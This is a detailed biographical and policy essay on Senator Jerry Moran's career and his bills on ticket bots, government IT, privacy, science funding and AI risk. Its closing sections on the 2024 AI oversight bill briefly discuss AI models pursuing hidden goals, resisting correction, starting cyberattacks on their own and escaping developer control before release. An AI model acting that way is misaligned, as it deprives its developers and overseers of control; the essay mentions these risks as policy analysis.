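# Jerry Moran's political career and his work on technology, science funding and AI

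## Kansas lawyer, state senator and congressman, 1989–2011

Jerry Moran (born May 29, 1954) is an American lawyer and Republican politician who has represented Kansas in the United States Senate since January 2011. He served in the Kansas Senate from 1989 to 1997 and in the US House of Representatives from 1997 to 2011. Kansans reelected him to the US Senate in 2016 and 2022, and his current term runs to January 2029. He chairs the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs and, according to Ballotpedia's *Jerry Moran*, two subcommittees that deal with science and technology, one on appropriations and one on aviation, space and innovation. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who introduced a House bill in 2026 on reporting by AI developers, is a different member of Congress.

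### How committees give members influence over technology

Congress drafts most legislative detail in committees, so a member's influence over technology depends heavily on which ones he sits on. Authorizing committees write the laws that create federal programs and set their rules. In the Senate, the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, usually called Commerce, handles this for most technology matters. The Appropriations Committee writes the yearly laws that set how much federal agencies may spend, and it divides the work among twelve subcommittees. The subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies, known as CJS, covers agencies including NASA and the National Science Foundation.

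It also covers the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST shows how the two kinds of committee fit together. The Senate Commerce Committee writes the laws that set out what the agency must or may do. Such a law often names a sum for the work, but NIST cannot spend any of it until an appropriations law provides the money. The CJS subcommittee proposes that amount for each fiscal year, which starts on October 1 of the preceding calendar year. If Congress orders NIST to build a new testing program but appropriates nothing extra, NIST has to take the money from other work or do very little. Appropriators can also attach instructions to the money, in the bill or its accompanying report, and an agency has a strong reason to follow them because it will need the same subcommittee's goodwill the next year.

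A committee's chair comes from the majority party and decides which bills get a hearing, when members vote and what text they start from. The ranking member, the minority party's senior member, can't schedule anything but has staff and a role in negotiations. That role matters more on Appropriations than on most committees, because spending bills normally need sixty votes in the Senate and one party rarely has that many. When the majority changes hands, so do the two posts, and the same senator can be ranking member in one Congress and chair in the next, as Moran was on the CJS subcommittee.

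Ballotpedia lists Moran as a member of both the Senate Commerce and Appropriations committees since 2015. Before joining them, he worked in small-town banking, county law and farm policy.

### Education, law and the Kansas Senate

Moran grew up in Plainville, Kansas. Nutting (2015), in *Jerry Moran (R-KS)* for Bloomberg News, reported that his father worked in the oil fields and his mother was a secretary for the electric company. Moran was the first in his family to go to college. He started at Fort Hays State in nearby Hays, then transferred to the University of Kansas, where he earned an economics degree in 1976. In the summer of 1974 he interned for his congressman, the Republican Keith Sebelius, while the House was preparing to impeach President Richard Nixon. Pat Roberts also worked in that office. Moran later succeeded him in the House and served with him in the Senate.

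After college he worked as a banker and then went to the University of Kansas law school. He finished in 1981, according to the official Biographical Directory of Congress, as reprinted in Voteview's *MORAN, Jerry (1954-)*, and the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressional Directory for the 116th Congress (2019-2020)* (2020). Moran's own Senate website at one time listed 1982, but the official directories are the better authority.

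Moran practiced law first at a large Kansas City firm and later in Hays, and taught political science part-time at Fort Hays State. He also held two public legal jobs, as a special assistant attorney general for the state from 1982 to 1985 and as deputy attorney of Rooks County, which includes Plainville, from 1987 to 1995. The second job overlapped with his first six years in the Kansas Senate, the upper chamber of a part-time legislature. He won his seat in 1988 by narrowly beating a heavily favored Democratic incumbent in what Nutting called an uphill campaign. His colleagues made him vice president of the chamber for 1993–1995 and majority leader for 1995–1997.

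A 1994 dispute over the death penalty gives some idea of how he worked there. Kansas had been without a death penalty since 1972, when the US Supreme Court struck down all existing state death penalty laws. On February 11, 1994, the Kansas House passed a bill to restore it by 70 votes to 55. According to Martino (1994), in *Houses split on death penalty*, the bill covered every premeditated murder and also felony murder, so prosecutors could have sought the death penalty for someone who took part in a fatal crime without killing anyone.

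The bill then went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which Moran chaired. He supported the death penalty, but the committee was almost evenly split. He scheduled two days of hearings for the following week and hoped to hold a vote the week after. Hanna (1994), in *Death penalty passes in the House 70-55*, quoted him as saying, "My guess is it's narrow in committee and narrow on the floor."

He was right about the committee, which approved a bill on February 24 by 7 votes to 6, though it was no longer the version the House had passed. *Committee passes death penalty bill* (Martino, 1994) describes an amendment by Dick Rock, a Democrat, that limited the penalty to seven kinds of murder, such as contract killing or the killing of a police officer. Dick Bond, a Republican, wanted imprisonment until death instead and lost by one vote. Bond also thought the list made little sense, since it allowed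 the state to execute someone who killed two people in one act but not someone who killed one person a week. Martino did not report how each member voted.

The full Senate passed the narrow version on March 1, and the two chambers argued for the next month. Greg Packer, who had introduced the House bill, called the Senate's weak. Mark Parkinson, the Senate bill's chief sponsor, replied that the Senate could not pass anything stronger. By his count, the bill would have applied to eight people in the previous year. In mid-March, senators told House negotiators that they could have the Senate version or no bill at all (The University Daily Kansan, *Senators give ultimatum on death bill*, 1994). The House gave way on April 8, by 67 to 58 (Martino, *Kansas House passes capital punishment, 67-58*, 1994). Governor Joan Finney did not believe in the death penalty but had made a campaign promise about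 it, and she let the bill become law without her signature (Hanna, *Finney follows promise, not heart*, 1994).

Tim Emert, the Republican who followed Moran as Judiciary chairman, told McLean (2019), in *Interview of Tim Emert, October 4, 2019*, that he had chaired the committee himself during the death penalty bill. Reporters at the time named Moran as chairman, and their accounts are more reliable than Emert's memory twenty-five years later. Emert attributed getting the post so early to a shortage of lawyers in the legislature. He thought there were perhaps four or five, most of whom no longer practiced. That shortage presumably helped Moran as well.

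Rock and Parkinson did more than Moran to work out the compromise. Moran, the committee's chairman, favored the bill in principle. Although his committee might well have killed it, he got it heard and voted on within two weeks of its passing the House. The resulting law was much narrower than the House had wanted. As of Emert's interview in 2019, Kansas had not executed anyone under it.

### The US House, 1997–2011

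Roberts gave up his House seat in 1996 to run for the US Senate, and Moran ran to succeed him. The First District of Kansas, which locals call the "Big First", includes western Kansas and is solidly Republican. Moran beat the Democrat John Divine with 74 percent of the vote, according to the Kansas Historical Society's *Moran, Jerry*. He served seven terms and, as Nutting noted, never won less than 70 percent of the vote. In several of those elections, the Democrats did not field a candidate.

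Although his opponents posed little threat, Moran held a town-hall meeting in every county of his district each year. The district covered 57,575 square miles and, in his last eight years there, included 69 counties. According to his office's *Congressman Jerry Moran Biography* (2010), his last three cars had run up more than 450,000 miles.

His committee work reflected the needs of his district. On the Agriculture Committee, he became ranking member of the subcommittee on commodity crops and risk management, which includes crop insurance. He also sat on the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee and the Veterans' Affairs Committee, where he chaired the Subcommittee on Health for a time. He helped lead the Rural Health Care Coalition, a group of House members concerned with medical care in thinly populated areas. In that role, he worked to restore small hospitals' lost Medicare payments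 and sponsored legislation to bring more doctors to places that lacked them. The National Rural Health Association gave him its top legislative award for his work on the hospital payments.

He voted with his party most of the time but broke with it on two of President George W. Bush's main domestic laws. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to test pupils regularly and held schools accountable for the results. Moran favored measuring schools but voted against the act because he thought it left them too little flexibility. In 2003 he opposed the law that added prescription drug coverage to Medicare. Nutting's explanation is that Moran broke with his party when doing so served his rural constituents. That fits much of his record, including his support for opening trade with Cuba to sell more farm goods, but it fits the Medicare vote less well, since most members from rural districts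 voted for the law.

None of this work formally involved technology. In the House, telecommunications law belongs mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee and civilian research mainly to the Science Committee, and Moran sat on neither. He may still have dealt with technology, since the Agriculture Committee helps oversee federal lending for rural broadband, and anyone working on rural hospitals would eventually encounter telemedicine, the treatment of patients at a distance by video or telephone. A one-page biography that the Office of Congressman Jerry Moran published in 2010 mentioned neither subject in summarizing his House work, but it is too short to show that he did nothing on them in fourteen years. His committee role in technology began in the Senate.

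Moran consistently criticized federal spending and boasted of having opposed every stimulus and bailout plan that came before Congress. His record on earmarks, which direct federal money to particular projects at the request of a member of Congress, was harder to reconcile with this. He argued that earmarks were a way of getting members to vote for spending "we can't afford", but David Weigel, a journalist at Slate, pointed out that Moran had himself requested $19.4 million of them in the 2010 budget. A member can think earmarks harmful and still not want his district to be the only one without them, though the practice survives because most members reason that way.

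### The 2010 Senate election

Earmarks came up again when Moran ran for the Senate. Sam Brownback, the Republican who held the seat, had promised to limit his terms and was running for governor. Moran's main rival for the Republican nomination was Todd Tiahrt, a fellow Kansas congressman who sat on the House Appropriations Committee and faced accusations of excessive earmarking. Between 2006 and 2008, Tiahrt was the sole sponsor of 63 earmarks worth $53.9 million, compared with 29 worth $13.4 million for Moran. Some of that gap probably reflects Tiahrt's committee seat rather than a difference in principle, since members who write the spending bills can more easily add projects to them.

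Both men presented themselves as the true conservative in the race, and national conservatives split between them. Jim DeMint and Tom Coburn, two of the Senate's best-known opponents of earmarks, backed Moran, as did John McCain. Sarah Palin, Karl Rove and the anti-abortion group Kansans for Life backed Tiahrt. Tiahrt led the first published poll, in February 2009, by 24 percent to 19. Moran led the next ten, by as much as 23 points in May 2010 but by only ten in the last. He won on August 3 with 49.8 percent of the vote to Tiahrt's 44.6, or 161,407 votes to 144,372. Two minor candidates shared the rest.

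Moran was almost certain to win the general election because Kansas had not elected a Democrat to the US Senate since 1932. The Democratic nominee, Lisa Johnston, was an administrator at Baker University who had never run for office before. Her campaign took in $10,627, compared with about $2.7 million for Moran's. The two never debated. On November 2, Moran won 70.1 percent to 26.4 percent and carried all but two of the state's 105 counties.

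## Technology and science work in the US Senate, 2011–2024

Moran spent his first four years in the Senate in the minority. From 2013 to 2015 he chaired the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign organization for Senate races. In the 2014 elections, Republicans gained nine seats and took control of the Senate. Kansans reelected Moran in 2016 with 62 percent of the vote and in 2022 with 60 percent.

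After Republicans won the Senate majority in 2014, Moran began chairing subcommittees. A biography carried by Bloomberg Government after that election lists him as chairman of the Appropriations subcommittee on agriculture and a member of the Commerce Committee. By September 2016 he also chaired the Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, product safety, insurance and data security, according to the printed hearing record *Examining the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2017). He kept that post when he became chairman of the Appropriations subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) in April 2018. *Shelby, Leahy Announce Senate Appropriations Subcommittee Leadership for 116th Congress* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2019) lists him as CJS chairman for 2019–2020. After Democrats won the majority, he became the subcommittee's ranking member. *U.S.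 Senator Jerry Moran*, published by his office, lists him in that role for 2021–2022, and he remained in it through 2024.

### The Startup Act

Moran introduced his first large technology bill, the Startup Act, with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in December 2011, before he held any of these chairmanships. The bill aimed to get more Americans and immigrants to found companies. It drew on research by the Kauffman Foundation, a Kansas City charity that studies entrepreneurship. The CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, particularly praised the immigration provisions in its statement *Startup Act Could Unleash the Power of Entrepreneurship* (2011).

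Those provisions responded to a common complaint that many foreign scientists and engineers trained at American universities struggle to get permission to stay, and that immigration law offers few routes to people who want to start a company rather than work for one. The bill would have created up to 50,000 conditional visas for foreign students who earned advanced degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics in the United States. Another 75,000 would have gone to immigrants already in the country legally who wanted to start a business. Founders whose companies met set targets for investment and hiring within three years could eventually apply for permanent residence. The bill would also have ended per-country caps on work visas.

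Apart from its immigration provisions, Graham's *Sen. Warner introduces Startup Act 3.0* described tax changes to encourage investment in new companies, help for universities in turning research into products, and a better process for writing regulations. When Moran and Warner tried again in 2017 with Roy Blunt and Amy Klobuchar, Nextgov's *Startup-Friendly Bill Would Remove Visa Caps, Regulations For Entrepreneurs* presented the bill as a response to historically low rates of business creation.

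None of the versions became law. The February 2019 version never got past the Judiciary Committee, and ProPublica linked it to five similar bills from other Congresses. In an article that CCME, Morocco's council for its citizens abroad, reposted, Moran called the immigration provisions the most valuable part for entrepreneurs and probably the hardest to get through Congress and the White House. He never dropped them to help the rest of the bill pass. That choice was defensible if they were the most valuable part, but it kept the bill dependent on immigration politics and on a committee where he had no seat.

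He had more success with a smaller part of the same agenda. The Economic Development Administration, a Commerce Department agency, runs a grant program for regional innovation, and the 2017 bill would have modernized one of the agency's programs. As an appropriator, Moran could support such grants without passing the Startup Act. When he became CJS chairman, the head of the Enterprise Center in Johnson County, Kansas, credited him in a release from his office with helping to expand the program.

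### The BOTS Act

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, was much narrower and took five months. Ticket bots are programs that buy event tickets faster than people can. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2016), explained how they work. A bot checks a seller's website continuously for new tickets and reserves them as soon as they appear. It then buys them under enough names, addresses and card numbers to pass for separate customers. It also defeats the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines.

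Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, gave the subcommittee figures from a three-year investigation. One bot had bought more than 1,000 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden within a minute. Resellers charged about 50 percent over face value on average and occasionally more than 1,000 percent. One bot user took in over $40 million a year. Schneiderman argued that state bans could not deter people earning that much, because they could pay New York's penalties out of profits from states where bots were legal.

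Moran introduced the bill on July 13, 2016, with the Democrats Richard Blumenthal and Chuck Schumer and the Republican Deb Fischer. At the September hearing he defended resale, even at high prices, and objected only to bots "cutting in line" so that ordinary buyers never had a chance at face value. This narrow focus probably made the bill easier to pass, because StubHub, the resale site, supported legislation against bots but would hardly have supported a limit on resale prices. The bill therefore did not address most of the public's complaints about ticket prices, and Blumenthal called it a good but modest step.

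As enacted, the U.S. Congress' *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2016) chiefly bans getting around any technical control that a ticket issuer uses to enforce purchase limits or the order of buying. It also bans selling tickets obtained this way if the seller took part in the conduct, could control it, or knew or should have known about it. This prevents a reseller from hiring someone else to run the bot and then pleading ignorance. The law exempts security researchers and investigators, and it applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

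The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces the act, and state attorneys general may sue on behalf of their residents. Schneiderman had suggested several changes to the bill, and Congress made at least one of them. The bill he reviewed covered only a ticket issuer's website, and he wanted it to cover phone apps and sales through other companies' platforms too. The final text covers any "website or online service" that the issuer uses. He also wanted states to collect the same civil penalties as the FTC, but the final text lets them seek injunctions and compensation for residents without those penalties, which makes a state lawsuit less of a threat to a rich defendant.

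The committee approved the bill unanimously on September 21. The Senate passed it on November 30 and the House on December 7, and President Barack Obama signed it a week later. In a statement from Senator Jerry Moran's office (2016), the manager of Wichita's Intrust Bank Arena welcomed the law.

The committee wrongly reported that nobody had described any enforcement of the bot bans in about a dozen states. Three months earlier, Schneiderman had told Moran's subcommittee that his office had reached settlements worth millions of dollars, including $600,000 from a company that bought 520 Beyoncé tickets in three minutes. The error bears on the need for the federal law because states could enforce their own bans, though New York may have been unusual in trying. Federal enforcement was also sparse. The Congressional Budget Office had expected the FTC to pursue few cases, and the agency did not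 bring its first until January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers.

### The Modernizing Government Technology Act

Federal agencies run many old computer systems that cost a lot to maintain and are hard to secure. This is partly because of how Congress funds them. An agency that saves money by retiring an old system usually can't keep the savings for its next project, since most annual appropriations expire at the end of the fiscal year, so it has little incentive to save. Replacing a large system can also take longer than the year in which the money is available.

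Moran and Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat who also sat on both Commerce and Appropriations, had promoted a 2014 law that gave agencies' chief information officers more control over their systems. On April 28, 2017, they introduced the Modernizing Government Technology Act, which Senator Udall's office said would let 24 agencies set up working capital funds for information technology. An agency that saved money by streamlining its systems could put the savings in its fund and spend them on further modernization for up to three years. The text that U.S. Congress (2017) enacted limits the money to purposes such as replacing old systems and moving to commercial cloud services.

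The act also created a central fund that agencies could apply to for larger projects. Obama had proposed $3.1 billion for such a fund. Will Hurd, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the House, rewrote his bill to reduce the cost to $500 million. The version in the Senate's defense bill specified no amount and relied mainly on the agencies' own budgets (Federal Times, 2017). Leaving out the amount made the bill easier to pass but postponed the decision about whether to finance the central fund.

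Moran and Udall attached their bill to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress almost always passes. Senator Udall's office noted that the Senate accepted the amendment by unanimous voice vote. Senator Jerry Moran's office (2017) reported that the Senate then passed the whole defense bill by 89 votes to 8. President Donald Trump signed the act in December 2017.

The central fund, now called the Technology Modernization Fund, started with $100 million in 2018 and received much smaller sums over the next few years. Its only large increase, $1 billion, came from the 2021 pandemic relief law, which no Republican senator voted for.

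### The consumer privacy bills

As chairman of the consumer protection subcommittee, Moran also worked on data privacy. The United States has federal privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical and credit records, but no general one. California passed a general privacy law in 2018, and other states were considering their own. On March 12, 2020, Moran introduced the Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act.

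Under the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act of 2020*, a company could collect or use personal data only with consent or for a listed purpose. For most data, people would be taken to have consented if they received a notice and did not decline within a reasonable time. Sensitive data would require express consent. This included health information, biometric data such as fingerprints, precise location, religion and the contents of private messages. A company would also need express consent to pass data to others for a purpose not on the list. People could ask to see, correct or delete the data a company held about them.

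The Congressional Research Service's *Watching the Watchers* compared this bill with five other proposals and found that most worked in broadly the same way. They differed on which agency should enforce the rules, whether individuals could sue and what should happen to state laws.

Moran's bill would have made the FTC the enforcer and required the agency, which then employed about 1,100 people, to hire at least 440 more. It authorized whatever money this required, though appropriators would still have had to provide it. The maximum penalty for a knowing violation was $42,530 multiplied by the number of people affected, or about $425 million for a violation involving 10,000 people. State attorneys general could seek the same penalties, a power that the BOTS Act had not given them.

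Individuals could not sue under the bill. It would also preempt, or override, state law on nearly everything to do with the privacy or security of personal data. It would leave in place state laws in certain areas, including data breach notices, student records, health information, employment and discrimination, as long as they did not conflict with the federal act.

Most of the bill would have taken effect a year after enactment, but the section displacing state laws would have applied immediately. Californians would have lost much of their state's protection a year before the federal rules replaced it. The immediate start may have been meant to prevent new state laws during that year, but the section was not limited to new laws.

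Moran argued that the bill was needed because consumers lacked protection and businesses faced too many different rules. When he reintroduced it in 2021, he warned of "a growing patchwork of state laws" (Ripon Advance, *Moran sponsors bill to establish federal consumer data privacy standard*, 2021). The argument has some merit, especially for small companies that sell in many states and can't afford a lawyer for each.

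Privacy advocates answered that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. Public Citizen took this position in *Grading Digital Privacy Proposals in Congress*, which seems to predate Moran's bill, citing California's law and the biometric privacy laws of Illinois and Texas. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without permission, and Moran's bill would have ended most such suits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, also looked for a right to sue and a new data protection agency in privacy bills, and Moran's had neither. Still, EPIC gave his bill a B in *Grading on a Curve* (2020), a higher grade than it gave the bill by Roger Wicker, the Republican who then chaired the full Commerce Committee.

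The bill would have benefited people in some states more than others. Kansas had no general privacy law, so its residents would have gained new rights. In California, the bill would have replaced a law that the state could strengthen with one that only Congress could change, and Congress rarely revises such laws quickly.

The bill attracted no cosponsors in 2020 and died in committee. LegiScan's *Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act of 2021* (2021) shows that the 2021 version, introduced on April 29, also had no cosponsors and died in committee. Moran introduced the bill again on March 25, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the ban on private suits, the preemption of state law and the $42,530 figure, which is not adjusted for six years of inflation. By then about twenty states had general privacy laws, which makes the patchwork a bigger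 burden than it was in 2020 but also means the bill would displace far more state law.

### Funding science through the CJS subcommittee

The CJS chairmanship made Moran responsible for a bill that Congress had to deal with every year. He and Warner already led the Senate Aerospace Caucus, but he was less known in space policy circles than his predecessor, Richard Shelby of Alabama, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Shelby Takes Over Senate Appropriations Committee, Defense Subcommittee; Moran to Chair CJS*. Several Kansas interests had reason to be pleased. Wichita is a center of aircraft manufacturing, and NASA funds aeronautics research as well as spaceflight. The Kansas Farm Bureau welcomed the appointment because of farm exports, since the subcommittee funds the office that negotiates trade agreements.

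Moran wrote his first CJS bill, for fiscal year 2019, with Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the ranking Democrat. In *Chairman Jerry Moran Opening Statement* (Moran, 2018), he thanked her for finding common ground on a bill with "no shortage of contentious issues". The full Appropriations Committee approved it in June 2018 by 30 votes to 1. The bill was $3.4 billion larger than the previous year's law, according to the committee's summary (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2018). It fits poorly with Moran's official biography, which continued to stress his opposition to "reckless spending" and his efforts on Appropriations to cut it.

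The final spending law for 2019 provided $21.5 billion for NASA, up from $20.7 billion the year before, and $8.1 billion for the National Science Foundation, up from $7.8 billion. NIST's funding fell from $1.2 billion to just under $1 billion, mainly because Congress provided less for its buildings. The agency's main research account stayed level.

On July 27, 2022, when Moran was ranking member, the Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act by 64 votes to 33. He was one of 17 Republicans who voted for it. The act provided about $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research in the United States. It also authorized large funding increases for science agencies, but Congress would have to provide that money through later appropriations laws.

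The CHIPS and Science Act had authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation for fiscal year 2024, but Congress appropriated $9.1 billion, about $800 million less than the year before. NASA received $24.9 billion and NIST about $1.5 billion, both also less than in 2023. Moran was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that set those amounts, but he was not mainly responsible for the cuts. In June 2023 Congress and President Joe Biden had agreed to limit total spending in return for raising the federal debt limit, which restricted how much the subcommittee could allocate.

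## Bills on AI risk, 2023–2024

In November 2023, Moran introduced a bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI. In December 2024, he cosponsored a bill led by Mitt Romney of Utah that would have let the Commerce Department stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. Congress passed neither bill.

### The Federal AI Risk Management Act

In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, as Congress had told it to. The framework is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the harm an AI system might do, and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An agency that wanted software to flag suspicious benefit claims, for example, would put somebody in charge of it, work out whom a mistaken flag would hurt and measure how often mistakes happened. It would then decide whether to fix the system, have staff check its results or drop it. Some companies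 adopted the framework, but federal agencies didn't have to.

Moran and Mark Warner, his partner on the Startup Act, wanted to require federal agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Their Senate bill, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023*, would have given NIST a year to write guidance for agencies and the president's budget office another 180 days to order agencies to follow it. Suppliers would have had to attest that they met NIST's standards before an agency could buy from them, and draft contract terms would have required them to open their data and models to testing. The council that writes federal purchasing rules would then have had another year to put these requirements into regulations, so the full system could have taken two and a half years to put in place.

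The bill exempted national security systems, including those for weapons and intelligence, so it did not cover some of the government's riskiest uses of AI. It also required NIST to review the testing of AI purchases across the government, a large new job for a research agency, but authorized no money for it.

Moran said it would be "naïve to ignore the risks" of AI, and named data privacy and the difficulty of verifying AI-generated data. His *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023) included endorsements from Microsoft and the software companies Workday and Okta. Workday called itself an early adopter of the framework, and a company that already followed it stood to gain if the government required competitors to do the same. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist with no such interest, supported the bill because agencies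 often lack the expertise to judge the AI they buy, even when they use it for important decisions. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, also rated the bill favorably in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023/2024* (2024).

Moran introduced his AI risk management bill three days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Nextgov's *New bill aims to codify NIST AI risk management in federal procurement* (2023) described the bill as a way to put much of that order into law. This would have made the policy harder to undo, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025. By then, Biden's budget office had given agencies binding rules on risky uses of AI, which achieved part of what Moran wanted, but Trump's budget office replaced those rules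 that April.

Moran had already tried and failed to add similar language to the 2023 defense bill, the route that had worked for his government technology act, according to *Senators push to give Biden's AI order more teeth*. The new bill went to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where neither he nor Warner had a seat. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a House version with one Democratic and two Republican colleagues in January 2024 (Representative Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu, Nunn, Beyer and Molinaro Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2024)). That summer the Senate committee approved a different bill on agencies' use of AI, by its chairman, Gary Peters. Congress Docket's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* lists no action on Moran's bill after its referral on the day he introduced it, and it lapsed in January 2025.

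### The AI Safety Institute

In the same week as Moran's bill, the Biden administration launched the US AI Safety Institute, an office in NIST that would write guidance on advanced AI and test models for dangerous abilities. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not require access to a model or block its release.

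In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation, but the office stayed in NIST and kept testing models for national security risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed expanding CAISI and having it also coordinate the government's response to an AI crisis.

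### The April 2024 framework

On April 16, 2024, Romney, Moran, the Rhode Island Democrat Jack Reed and the Maine independent Angus King wrote to the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. In their letter (Senator Jack Reed, 2024), they proposed federal oversight of what they called extreme risks, in which future AI models would help people develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They left fraud, bias and disinformation to other proposals.

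The senators' evidence was mixed. They acknowledged that a determined person could already find much of the relevant information online, but worried that a chatbot would collect it in one place for people without expertise. They cited an early report on an experiment by RAND, a research organization, in which teams planned biological attacks. RAND had published the results by then, but the letter did not mention them. Teams with a chatbot and the internet had not produced significantly better plans than teams with the internet alone. Still, RAND had tested the models of 2023, and the senators were proposing rules for much more powerful ones.

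Under the framework, a developer would have had to notify an oversight body before training a frontier model, protect the model against theft and obtain a license before releasing it. Licenses would have come in tiers, so a low-risk model might be approved for open release, which lets anyone download and modify it, while a riskier model might be available only to vetted customers. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have had to report large purchases and verify their customers' identities.

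The senators gave four options for the oversight body:

- A new interagency group modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.
- The Commerce Department, which already had NIST and the bureau that runs export controls.
- The Energy Department, which has supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets.
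- An entirely new agency.

In his April statement for Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Moran did not choose among the options. He said the proposal was meant "to begin the discussion" of how to reduce national security risks while American innovators kept their lead. Romney went further and spoke of risks to "our humanity at large". In December, Romney's statement on the bill mentioned only national security, and Moran's opened with the same two sentences as his April statement.

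### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Romney introduced the bill, S. 5616, on December 19, 2024, with Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as cosponsors. Moran said the sponsors wrote it after hearing from the technology industry, the government and others. It was milder than the framework because they had dropped the license and the duty to notify the government before training. They chose the Commerce Department as overseer and proposed a new AI Safety Review Office there, led by an under secretary subject to Senate confirmation.

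The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* covered only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either broadly capable general models or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations. The access condition was poorly drafted, because the bill required tests before release, when a model is not yet accessible to anyone. A court would probably have read the condition to include models that a company was about to offer to Americans.

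Another provision would have required owners of data centers for training covered models to report any with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. To give a sense of scale, such a center running at full speed would need 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of theoretical speed, so a run of that size would take about a month.

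A company that wanted to sell access to a general model trained above the threshold would first have tested the model itself, using an evaluation that the new office had designed. Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* called this a "take-home test". The evaluation would have measured how much the model added to "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a covered model. RAND's experiment made a similar comparison. The baseline included smaller AI models, so it would have risen as they improved. Rival models above the threshold did not count, so the company could not have defended its model by showing that a competitor's was just as dangerous.

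The company would then have sent the office its results with a written notice. The office could have opened a review, which it would have had to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. It would have graded the results against a standard rubric and could have demanded more material. If it found that the company had not done enough to reduce the listed risks, it could have banned the release, but would have had to explain why. The company could then have fixed the model and asked for a second review, or appealed to the secretary of commerce. The second review and the appeal would each have had a 90-day limit.

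Anyone who knowingly released a banned model faced up to ten years in prison. The act also required developers to follow the office's standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and to protect their models from theft. Chip sellers and cloud companies had to check the identity of foreign customers. Breaking any of these rules could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

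The bill authorized $50 million for the office. The request for that money would have gone to Moran's CJS subcommittee.

### What the bill left out

The bill allowed the office to require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office could only study other dangers and report on them to Congress every two years, starting within three years of enactment.

This excluded most of what researchers call misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies this problem, had raised it months earlier. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators for taking extreme risks seriously but asked them to address loss of control as well as misuse, since an AI system could cause a catastrophe even when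 the people using it mean well. The sponsors did not add loss of control to the required tests. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework lists it alongside cyber and weapons risks.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supported the bill, described it as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment (MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). This is partly right, because a test of whether a model can break into computer systems is relevant whether a criminal directs the attack or the model starts it by itself. But the test would have measured what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked. It would have looked for hidden goals or a tendency to resist correction only if these bore on one of the listed threats.

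The bill also defined deployment as giving access to people outside the company. A developer that kept a model for internal use would still have had to follow the red-teaming standards during development and training, but those covered only the same listed risks. It would not have had to run the office's evaluation, and the office could not have banned the internal use. Leaving the evaluation and any ban until release makes sense if the worry is a terrorist using the model, but less sense if the model might escape its developer's control, because that could happen before any customer had used it.

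### Arguments for and against

Supporters said the bill offered a lot of security for little burden. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) cited the 90-day deadline and a "presumption of approval", backed by severe penalties. The sponsors' summary also promised this presumption. The bill does not use the phrase but worked roughly that way, since a company needed no permission and the office had to justify a ban.

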